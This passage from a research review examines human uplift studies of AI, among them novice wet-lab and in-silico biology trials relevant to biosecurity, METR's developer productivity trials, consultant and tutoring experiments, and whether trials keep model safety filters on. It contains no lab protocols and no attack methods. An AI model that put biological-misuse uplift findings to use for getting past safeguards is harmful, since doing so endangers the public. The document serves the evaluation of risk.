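Fixing the advice might have turned a slightly negative uplift into a positive one. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had used the right materials and method and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The AI group's success rate would then have been 32%, compared with 18% for the control group, which worked without AI. That would have raised the ratio from 0.85 to about 1.75. If the 31 who chose wrongly were only half as good at the bench as the others,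 the ratio would have been about 1.3. The size of the improvement therefore depends on how good those 31 were at the bench, which nobody measured.

The reanalysis also compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026. The newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and they gave much better advice in response to poor prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. That seems likely for cloning, since wrong choices accounted for so many of the failures. But this prediction is based on the quality of the advice, because no novices used the newer models in a laboratory. People might still misread good advice, and some of those who chose the right materials would still fail at the lab work.

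SecureBio has taken a side in this debate. In October 2026, it published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, in which Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that security experts rely too heavily on beginners lacking those skills. Mak also worked on the reanalysis. This is a reason to check its interpretation carefully, but the counts come from what participants wrote in their notebooks at the time.

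### A larger effect at the computer

A few days after the laboratory results came out in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a much larger effect among novices working at computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, gave novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for some problems. People with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all of which were also available in the laboratory trial.

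One group of ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, each person alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. A second group of 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks, each with or without AI.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than controls, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, so it compares odds of success rather than success rates. Accuracy was about 5% for controls and just over 17% for novices with AI, roughly three and a half times as high, which is still a very large effect. On a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, people with AI scored 28% and people without it scored 5%. Experts without AI scored 22%, though they had at most half an hour per question.

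Models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49%, novices with models 25% and experts 33%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the models scored 61% and novices with models 42%. Of the participants with AI, 83% tried to check the models' output, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. A novice who overrules a more accurate model will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

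Novices with AI clearly beat the models on one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. They scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone. However, a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on the benchmark early. Access to those posts may explain part of the novices' lead.

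On another benchmark, a long virology design problem, people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI gave no advantage because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### Why did the two studies differ?

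The obvious explanation is that one study tested hands-on work and the other tested knowledge and reasoning. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's comparison of the two studies, gives this explanation and concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. YouTube's popularity in the laboratory supports this explanation, because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in words.

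But the pattern within the laboratory trial does not fit this explanation very well. If AI failed at hands-on work, it should have helped least with cell culture, which depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet the gain in percentage points was largest there. AI should have helped most with the reasoning at the start of molecular cloning, but the recoding found many wrong choices at that stage. The differences between tasks are small enough for chance to have produced them, so the pattern does not refute the explanation, but it does suggest that physical skill was only part of the problem.

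The age of the models can't explain the gap either, since the two studies used largely the same ones. Refusals can't explain it, because the laboratory trial ran with the safety classifiers off, and in the computer study about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards.

Some of the gap between the studies comes from how they report their results. An odds ratio is further from 1 than the ratio of success rates, especially when success is common. For cell culture, the odds ratio was about 1.8, while the ratio of success rates was 1.25. With the baseline held at 5%, the computer study's result converts to a ratio of success rates of about 3.6 (interval roughly 2.4 to 5.3). The estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). These intervals overlap slightly, so the true effects may be closer together than the headline results,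 but chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The control groups' success rates also matter. In cell culture, 55% of people succeeded without AI, so even a perfect assistant could not have multiplied the success rate by more than about 1.8. The control group's rate in the computer study was 5%, which left room for a much larger increase. This cannot be the whole explanation, because AI also produced no large gain in cloning, virus production or RNA measurement, where few people in the laboratory control group succeeded.

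Another difference is that participants at computers had a question written by an expert, with the necessary details included, which they could give to a model unchanged. In the laboratory, participants had to notice that something was wrong, decide what mattered and put it into words. Members of the public faced a similar difficulty when they described symptoms to a chatbot in the Oxford trial. The 2025 models' poor performance on badly written prompts fits this explanation, and so does their bad advice on cloning, where a useful answer depended on the participant supplying the right sequences. Neither study gave some of the laboratory novices a well-written description of their problem to pass on, which would have tested the explanation directly.

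An error can also do more harm in the laboratory than on a benchmark. On a benchmark, a model that is right half the time can greatly improve the score of someone who would otherwise get 5%, because each answer is scored separately. In the laboratory, one wrong choice of materials could spoil days of good work. Participants could try again, but first they had to realise that the materials were the problem, and a confident explanation from a model might have persuaded them to look for the fault elsewhere.

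These explanations could all be partly true, and further experiments could separate them. *From Protocol to Pipette* proposes a study in which novices use AI to design the work, and trained staff or automated equipment carry it out. If the novices' designs succeeded much more often with AI than without it, hands-on skill would look like the main obstacle in the original trial. If the designs still failed, the cause would more likely be the AI's advice or the way novices ask for it. The reverse experiment would give novices the correct materials and method and have them do the bench work, which would replace the disputed 41% with a direct measurement.

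## How does the choice of participants shape the result?

The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial were mostly undergraduates who lived near Boston and could spare 156 hours over a summer. Most beginners in biology don't fit that description. Any study with human participants has a similar gap between its sample and the population of interest, because researchers decide who is eligible, eligible people decide whether to volunteer, and some volunteers leave before the end.

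These filters can change the measured effect of AI as well as the average score. In an invented example, 100 programmers would each need ten hours for a job without AI. With AI, 60 of them would need nine hours, and the other 40, who are heavy users of AI, would need five. The average saving is 26%. If half of the heavy users refuse to join a study that might require them to work without AI, the average saving among the remaining programmers is 20%. If all of the heavy users refuse, it is 10%. The average time without AI is ten hours in every case, so researchers could not detect the problem from the control group's results. A filter can also change the average score without changing the measured effect. If AI saves fast and slow programmers the same percentage of their time, a study that recruits only fast programmers will record shorter times in both groups but the same percentage saved.

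In general, if *τ* is the effect of AI on a person and *s* is that person's chance of passing all three filters, then

average effect in the sample = average effect in the population + Cov(*s*, *τ*) / mean of *s*

The covariance, Cov(*s*, *τ*), is negative when the people who gain most are the least likely to take part, and zero when taking part is unrelated to the gain. When half of the heavy users refuse, the covariance is −4.8 percentage points and the mean of *s* is 0.8. Dividing the covariance by the mean gives the drop of 6 points.

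It also matters when people drop out. If they drop out before random assignment, the two groups remain comparable, so the result is correct for those who took part but may not hold for anyone else. If they drop out afterwards, more may leave one group than the other. The groups then differ in more than their access to AI, so the result may be wrong even for the participants.

### Sixteen developers who were slower with AI

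Two trials by METR illustrate all three filters. The first, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), studied 16 open-source developers. Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Each developer therefore worked under both conditions, which is called a within-person design.

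The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They could ignore the AI if they thought it wouldn't help. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had actively worked on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

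The researchers estimated the effect with a regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log *F*

Here *T* is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The forecast, made before the coin flip, is a measure of difficulty. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (e^*β* − 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%). A simple comparison of average times gave a slowdown of 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were somewhat longer to begin with, and the regression corrects for that.

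The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning who did not take part were further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

A developer who has just finished a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, so they have to imagine the comparison. This is hard because AI changes how developers spend their time. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, which may have felt like progress, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some developers said AI made the work easier, others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. People may therefore mistake easier work for faster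 work, although the trial did not test this.

The developers misjudged AI's average effect but were better at judging which tasks suited it. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest time savings, and the slowdown grew steadily as their forecasts became less optimistic. Their ability to distinguish between tasks became important in the second trial.

### Who the sixteen were

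To join the trial, developers needed at least a year of professional experience and six months as an active maintainer of their project. The project normally needed at least 500 stars, which users of the website GitHub give to projects they like. The participants far exceeded these minimums. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

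These rules probably lowered the uplift. Someone who has maintained a program for years can often fix it from memory, while the AI starts without the project's unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence for this within the trial, where AI slowed developers more on tasks they already knew how to do. Earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks found that AI made developers 21% and 56% faster. Those studies also used different tools and tasks, so the choice of participants cannot account for the whole gap. Still, the 19% slowdown can't be assumed to hold for beginners or for people starting a new program.

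Fifty-one developers expressed interest in a survey. The researchers chose about 20 who had long experience of their projects and were able to take part, and 16 remained in the data. They stopped collecting work from three developers, two because their projects had paused and one who had used AI on many tasks meant to be done without it. Removing that last developer protected the comparison between work with and without AI, but it may also have excluded someone unusually keen on AI.

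Selection also affected the tasks. The researchers asked for tasks of two hours or less where possible, and one developer described the resulting tasks as ordinary work "sampled from the small end". Developers accidentally left 13 assigned tasks unfinished, seven without AI and six with it, and deliberately dropped another 24, mostly because the tasks proved too hard or no longer mattered. Among developers who left no tasks unfinished by accident, the slowdown was 21%, close to the main result, so unfinished tasks probably did not cause the slowdown.

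During recruitment, nobody told the researchers about being unwilling to give up AI. After the study, one participant said that such unwillingness would probably keep them out of a future study.

### The follow-up that METR could not trust

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when many programmers had already started using agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and newer projects. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks.

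| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both new intervals include an effect of zero. Improvement in AI probably explains some of the change from 19% more time to 18% less, but the first figure includes six developers who did not return, and those who did may have chosen different tasks. The small saving among new developers is surprising, because AI should help more with newer projects, where there is less to know. Chance could explain this, since the intervals overlap widely, but so could a shortage of enthusiastic AI users among the new recruits.

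METR (2026) called the data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered the trial very weak evidence of how much more. AI tools have improved considerably since the trial, so even a perfect estimate from it would be out of date.

### Which way did each problem push the estimate?

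More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. If AI would have saved them more time than it saved those who joined, the trial understated the average saving among all eligible developers. This is likely, provided that their beliefs about how much time AI saves them are at least roughly right. The first trial showed that developers can be wrong about whether AI saves them any time at all. A developer may also refuse because working without AI is unpleasant, even if it is no slower. The trial still probably understated the saving, but we cannot estimate by how much because the developers who declined did no tasks.

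Developers who did join could still withhold the tasks for which they most wanted to use AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If this developer had one such task and nine two-hour tasks on which AI made no difference, AI would cut the total time from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer submitted only the other nine tasks, the measured saving would be zero.

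This is the clearest case of downward bias, because developers in the first trial could tell which tasks suited AI. The size of the bias is still unknown, because the 30% to 50% figure counts developers rather than tasks, so a developer who withheld one task counts the same as one who withheld twenty. The value of the missing saving is also uncertain, because the developer might never have attempted the 20-hour task without AI. In that case, AI made extra work possible but did not free 18 hours. METR noticed this too, as some participants had begun choosing different kinds of work to suit their agents.

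The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour is harder to interpret because it could bias the estimate in either direction. A developer who expects a task to take ten extra hours without AI would earn $500 for those hours instead of $1,500. Lower pay should therefore drive away more of the developers who expect AI to save them the most time, which again biases the estimate downward. But it may also drive away very experienced developers whose time is expensive. If they gain less from AI than others, as the first trial suggests, losing them would push the estimate up. METR thinks that rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and that lower pay contributed. It cannot separate the two effects because everyone in the follow-up got the lower rate.

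Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had submitted if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of their unaided tasks. This happened after random assignment, so it could distort the comparison even for the developers who took part. Suppose each condition has ten tasks, five that take two hours and five that take six, and AI makes no difference. The average is four hours in both conditions. If developers abandon two of the six-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the unaided average falls to 3.5 hours, and AI appears to make people 14% slower.

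An adjustment for forecast difficulty, like the one in the 2025 regression, would correct this if the developers had known in advance which tasks were long. It would not help with tasks that were unexpectedly hard, which are probably the ones people are most likely to abandon. The bias could also run the other way. If developers skipped small, dull tasks because they were not worth doing by hand, the remaining unaided tasks would be too long on average and AI would look better than it was. Downward bias seems more likely, but METR doesn't describe the abandoned tasks in enough detail to be sure.

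Agents also made the time records less reliable. Some participants worked on something unrelated while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Counting the whole wait would make AI look slower, and leaving out time spent checking on the agent would make it look faster.

Because of these problems, METR described its estimate as a likely lower bound on the benefit of AI to these developers. This is reasonable, since the two best-documented problems, refusals and withheld tasks, both push the estimate down. The true benefit could still be lower, because the effects of lower pay and unfinished tasks are uncertain, and chance alone could have moved the result by ten percentage points or more. METR also thought that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias in the average. But the missing developers include the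 most active users of AI, whose results would be the best guide to where programming is heading.

### What the remedies cost

METR listed six ways to continue the research. Each one eases some of these problems at a price.

| Remedy | What it improves | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments | More people agree to take part and follow the rules | More money per hour, and little room for long projects |
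| Assigning each person to AI or no AI for all tasks | Less reason to hold back particular tasks | More people refuse, and the estimate is less precise |
| Giving people a fixed task | Nobody chooses what to submit | The task may not resemble their own work |
| Observing how developers already use AI | Nobody has to give up AI | No random assignment, so users and non-users may differ in other ways |
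| Questionnaires | People who would refuse a trial can answer | People misjudge their own speed |
| Testing agents alone | No participants to recruit | No direct measurement of what people gain |

Higher pay is the simplest remedy. If tasks in the follow-up took two hours on average, as they did in the first trial, paying the old rate for 800 of them would have cost about $160,000 more. That might have brought back developers who thought $50 was too little for the inconvenience. It would do less to bring back those who could no longer bear to work without AI, which one participant compared to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. In a shorter experiment, developers would spend less time without AI, but it would leave out the long projects on which an agent might save the most time.

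Randomizing people instead of tasks requires some participants to give up more. In METR's design, everyone could use AI for about half of their tasks. If a coin flip could take it away for the entire study, even more enthusiasts would refuse to take part, and those who lost access might leave. METR expects this to make the problem of missing developers worse. The problem of missing tasks would also remain. If participants choose their tasks after learning which group they are in, the two groups will choose different work. If they choose beforehand, they still have a reason to leave out tasks they would hate to do without AI.

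Randomly assigning developers instead of tasks would also make the estimate less precise. METR randomly assigned more than 800 tasks, and each developer's speed counted towards both conditions. If it had assigned developers, it would have had only 57 assignments, and a few unusually fast developers in one group could have changed the result.

A fixed task prevents people from choosing their work, but they can still refuse to take part. In its November 2026 pilot, METR also dealt with refusals by giving everyone one of two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI.

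In the first trial, developers remembered a 20% time saving when the measured effect was a 19% slowdown, which shows how far questionnaires could mislead. METR still hopes that careful wording, combined with records of how people spend their time, can produce useful answers. Questionnaires may be more useful for ranking tasks by how much AI helps than for measuring the average saving, since the developers' forecasts were informative about the ranking but badly wrong about the average.

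### Screening participants by skill

Some practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they prefer a carefully selected sample, even though it is smaller or less representative, because its members vary less and are more likely to stay in the study.

Screening participants can make a study's estimates much more precise. The number of participants needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation of their scores. If screening cuts the standard deviation from 20 points to 10, the study needs only a quarter as many people. This could decide whether a study that pays for months of laboratory time is affordable.

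When a study screens its participants, the result applies only to people who would have passed the screen. In Active Site's trial, novices who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture. Admitting only high scorers would have made the groups more alike and probably produced more successes, but it would not have shown whether AI helps an ordinary beginner. AI's measured effect could have been larger or smaller, since able people may use AI better but may also need it less.

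Researchers can reduce some of the noise without narrowing the population. They can measure skill at the start, sort people into skill bands and randomly assign people within each band, so that neither group gets most of the strongest participants by chance. They can also adjust for skill in the analysis. Paskov and colleagues report both approaches, along with screening, as ways to handle differences in how well people use AI. Estimating the effect separately in each band, however, requires many more participants.

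METR's first trial shows how much one participant can change such estimates. Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer corrected their self-reported experience with Cursor to over 100 hours. This developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks reduced the estimated benefit for experienced users to about zero.

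Selecting experienced AI users creates another problem. Willison, a software developer, suggested on the discussion site Hacker News that the participants were still learning the tools. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that people who rely heavily on AI may become worse at programming without it. If a study recruited only such people, AI might appear to save a lot of time, partly because they use it well and partly because they have become slower on their own. Their times with and without AI would be accurate, but researchers could not tell how much of the difference was due to lost skill.

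## How do training and the interface change the result?

Participants in a human uplift study differ in their skill at using AI. Researchers would usually like such differences to cancel out, but this skill is also part of what they want to measure, because how much a model helps people depends on how they use it. One interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete newcomers to generative AI would show little uplift, but might do well after six months of learning to use it.

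In an invented example, 70% of a population are casual users who gain 5 points from a model, and the other 30% are practised users who gain 25. A study that recruits a representative sample and trains nobody will find an average gain of 11 points. If a half-day course raises the casual users' gain to 12 points and doesn't change the practised users' gain, a study that gives everyone the course will find an average of 15.9 points. A study that recruits only practised users will find 25.

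The 11-point figure describes people as they are now. The 25-point figure describes committed users and is also a guess at what everyone else will gain after more practice, if they turn out to be equally capable. The 15.9-point figure describes a population in which everyone has taken the course, and such a population may not exist outside the study. Researchers might still prefer that figure if they think half a day of teaching is a fair substitute for the trial and error that anyone with a serious purpose would go through.

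In the same example, differences in skill add noise to the result. A group of 40 people with AI would include 12 practised users on average, but it might include 15 by chance, and the extra three would raise the measured uplift by 1.5 points. After the course, the two kinds of user differ by 13 points instead of 20, so the same imbalance would raise the uplift by only about 1 point. Training everyone makes the estimate less variable, but it also changes what the study estimates.

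If only the AI group takes the training course, the study measures the combined effect of the model and the course, and any gain from the course's general problem-solving advice counts as uplift. Active Site avoided this in its laboratory trial by training all participants before randomly assigning them to groups. Two trials with management consultants handled training differently.

### A tutorial with mixed results

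In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a tutorial of videos and documents on how to use it well (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). Comparing the two groups with GPT-4 separates the effect of the tutorial from the effect of access.

About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks on inventing and launching a new shoe. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could do this sort of work well from simple prompts. The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential to grow. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when it received all the material at once.

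| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: average mark out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Business case: mark for coherence out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe project, the tutorial increased the uplift in quality from 1.31 to 1.48 points, or by about 13%. That difference was statistically significant but small compared with the effect of having GPT-4 at all. It also depended on who did the marking, and the tutorial group's advantage was no longer significant when design students marked the ideas from the first task for creativity.

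On the business case, uplift was about −14 percentage points with GPT-4 alone and −24.5 with GPT-4 and the tutorial. If the tutorial made no difference, a gap this large between the two AI groups would occur about 8% of the time. The evidence that the tutorial reduced uplift is therefore suggestive, and it comes from a single task.

The time records are consistent with the tutorial making people more willing to accept GPT-4's answers. The tutorial group finished about five minutes sooner than the others who used GPT-4, a significant difference. Graders who did not know the right answer also gave the tutorial group's recommendations the highest marks for coherence, so smooth answers may have reassured the consultants too. The trial did not test this explanation, and better prompting could also have saved time.

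A tutorial, then, does not necessarily bring people closer to the most they could achieve with a model. This one taught people how to get answers, which helped when the answers were good. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities often involve tasks that a model can only partly do, and training of this kind could raise or lower the result on those tasks. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models would probably solve the business case, so the percentages are of historical interest. But the same thing could happen with a newer model on a harder task.

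### Training for work in another field

In March and April 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants data science problems outside their usual work (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*). They trained two groups for about 20 minutes each. One group learned to prompt ChatGPT for technical problems and then used it. The other learned to use Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

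Of the 986 consultants the researchers assigned, 573 began the experiment and 487 finished both tasks (260 with ChatGPT and 227 without). Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from coding, statistics and prediction. The researchers compared the consultants' scores with those of 44 BCG data scientists who worked without AI. The ChatGPT group outscored the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction.

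These figures compare people who had ChatGPT and a lesson in using it with people who had ordinary tools and a lesson in using those. Because both groups were taught, neither had an advantage merely from having had instruction. But the trial can't show how much ChatGPT would have added without the lesson, because no group had ChatGPT alone. This matters if the result is meant to describe the public, most of whom will never take such a lesson.

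People still differed widely in how well they used ChatGPT after a short lesson. BCG's own account of the study, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), reports that among people with ChatGPT, those with moderate coding experience scored 10 to 20 points higher than novices on all three tasks, including one that involved no coding. It suggests this is because programmers are used to breaking a problem into parts and checking each one. If so, some of what looks like skill with AI is skill at organising and checking work, which a 20-minute lesson on prompting will not teach.

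A higher assisted score did not always mean a larger uplift, though. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, gives separate results for consultants who were comfortable with coding. On statistics, these consultants gained 16 points from ChatGPT, compared with 20 for consultants as a whole, because they did fairly well without it. On prediction, where they appeared better able to use it, they gained 27 points, compared with about 17 overall.

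The researchers had expected that using ChatGPT would teach people what it could and couldn't do. Before and after the tasks, they showed everyone a set of problems and asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve each one. Working with ChatGPT for up to three hours greatly improved people's scores on the tasks, but afterwards they were worse than the control group at predicting which problems GPT-4 would solve, and too confident in it. They also did no better than the control group on technical questions that they had to answer without ChatGPT.

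### Learning when to trust the model

Poor judgement of this kind may explain a common finding about people who work with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images, rather than chatbots.

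To combine results from such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Only the first figure measures uplift. For example, a person who scores 50 alone and 70 with a model that scores 80 alone has an uplift of 20 points, but would have scored 80 by copying the model's answers.

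The same pattern appears with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the relevant papers and extract the results, and checked 30 papers themselves at each stage. From 420 papers, they estimated that people with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second estimate is less secure because most of the experiments had not tested the AI alone, so it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results.

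The shortfall may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025, revised August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyzed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Two people independently recorded features of each study that might help or hinder learning, such as practice rounds and whether participants found out the right answer after each case. A colleague settled any disagreements.

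The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with feedback, and these provided 98 of the 370 results. Berger and colleagues used a Bayesian regression to estimate how well people with AI performed, with and without feedback, compared with either people or AI alone, whichever was better. They repeated the analysis for the experiments in which the AI explained its advice.

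| Experiments | Number of results | *g* against the better of the two (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The estimated difference between experiments with and without feedback was 0.34 (interval −0.01 to 0.69), with an 84% probability that feedback was associated with better results. Where the AI gave explanations, the difference was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94), with a probability of 97%. Feedback made no clear difference where the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable they are. This is plausible, since a fluent explanation of a wrong answer could otherwise do harm.

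None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, so the reanalysis is much weaker evidence than a trial that did. Experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using simpler tasks with clear answers. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each study feature from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 versions. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but the most striking estimate still depends on 24 results from at most 10 studies. A lack of chances to learn could explain much of the shortfall or only a little of it.

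Designers of a human uplift study need to consider whether real users would get feedback. Novices in the laboratory trial could see that their cells had died, although they learned this late and had to guess why. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unclear feedback teaches people less. A study that reveals the answer after every question could overstate uplift for work in which mistakes stay hidden for weeks, while one that reveals no answers could understate uplift for a job like programming, where a faulty program often fails as soon as someone runs it.

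### One model, two tutors

The effect of AI can change even when the participants' skill and the model stay the same. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial in the autumn of 2023 with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with their books and notes only, or with one of two tutoring programs as well.

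Both programs used GPT-4 in similar chat windows, but they had different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. GPT Base's prompt contained the problem and an instruction to help the pupil solve it. GPT Tutor's prompt also contained the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer. Pupils could not see either prompt.

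| | Books and notes only | Change with GPT Base | Change with GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28% | +14 points | +36 points |
| Exam without help | 32% | −5 points | No detectable change |

Describing both GPT Base and GPT Tutor as "GPT-4 in a chat window" would be accurate, but it would not explain why GPT Tutor had more than twice the uplift of GPT Base. Most of the difference in practice scores probably came from the solutions in GPT Tutor's prompt. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer ten times on each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. In their regression, GPT Base raised pupils' marks by about 36 points on problems it always got right, much the same as GPT Tutor, but gave no benefit on problems where its reasoning was always wrong.

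Supplying good material is one of the main things that people who build AI products do, so the comparison is relevant even though GPT Tutor had the answers and arguably wasn't just another way of using the same model. In any field, somebody could add expert notes to a model's prompt, and its users might gain far more than people using the plain chatbot. A trial of the plain chatbot therefore measures the uplift from only one product built on the model.

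The exam scores probably fell for another reason: pupils did less of the work themselves and so learned less. Their most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer, and GPT-4's mistakes on a practice problem had little detectable effect on the matching exam problem. In a within-person design where participants solve one problem with AI and then a similar one without it, the AI may lower their unaided score in the same way, which makes the uplift look larger than it is.

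### Which parts of the system need describing?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists the model version, prompts, settings and interface among the details that studies often leave out. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, by contrast, report that everyone used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, with the default system prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how random the replies are). They built their own platform, so they could also record every prompt and reply.

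A product's name is seldom enough to identify what the tool could do. Wiles and colleagues described their tool as ChatGPT with GPT-4, but Sack and colleagues add that it included Advanced Data Analysis, a feature that lets the model run code on a user's files. When a task involves cleaning two sets of sales data, a chatbot that can run its own code and see the errors is a very different tool from one that can only suggest code.

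Agents widen this gap. In a chat, people carry out every step themselves and can make a mistake at each one. With an agent, a person may only state the goal and check the result, so the assisted score should depend less on the wording of each prompt and more on what the person delegates and how well they check the result. The three GPT-4 trials described here used chat, so their results are a poor guide to what the same people would gain from an agent. Many of the programmers in METR's follow-up were already using agents. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task reported larger gains, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that comparing experiments in this way does not establish the cause.

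Image input and search can change the result too. A model's ability to read photographs makes no difference to people who never send one, as many participants in the laboratory trial never did, so a study needs to report which features people used as well as which were available. A model that searches the web can give different answers on different days, even if the developer hasn't changed it, because the information online changes.

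Participants who are given access to a tool may not use it. In the Turkish trial, five class sessions went ahead without the assigned program, in some cases because the laptops arrived late. Bastani and colleagues still counted those pupils as having it. This preserves the randomized comparison, but the result is then the effect of offering the program, which will usually be smaller than the effect of using it.

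### Safety filters on or off

Researchers must also decide whether to leave a model's safety filters on or have the developer turn them off. With the filters off, as in the laboratory trial, they estimate what the model could contribute if somebody got past its safeguards without any effort. With the filters on, they estimate what a customer can get from the product as sold. Suppose 20% of participants succeed without the model, 50% with the unfiltered model, and 25% with the filtered one. The uplift is 30 percentage points without filters and 5 with them, so the filters prevented 25 points of uplift among those participants.

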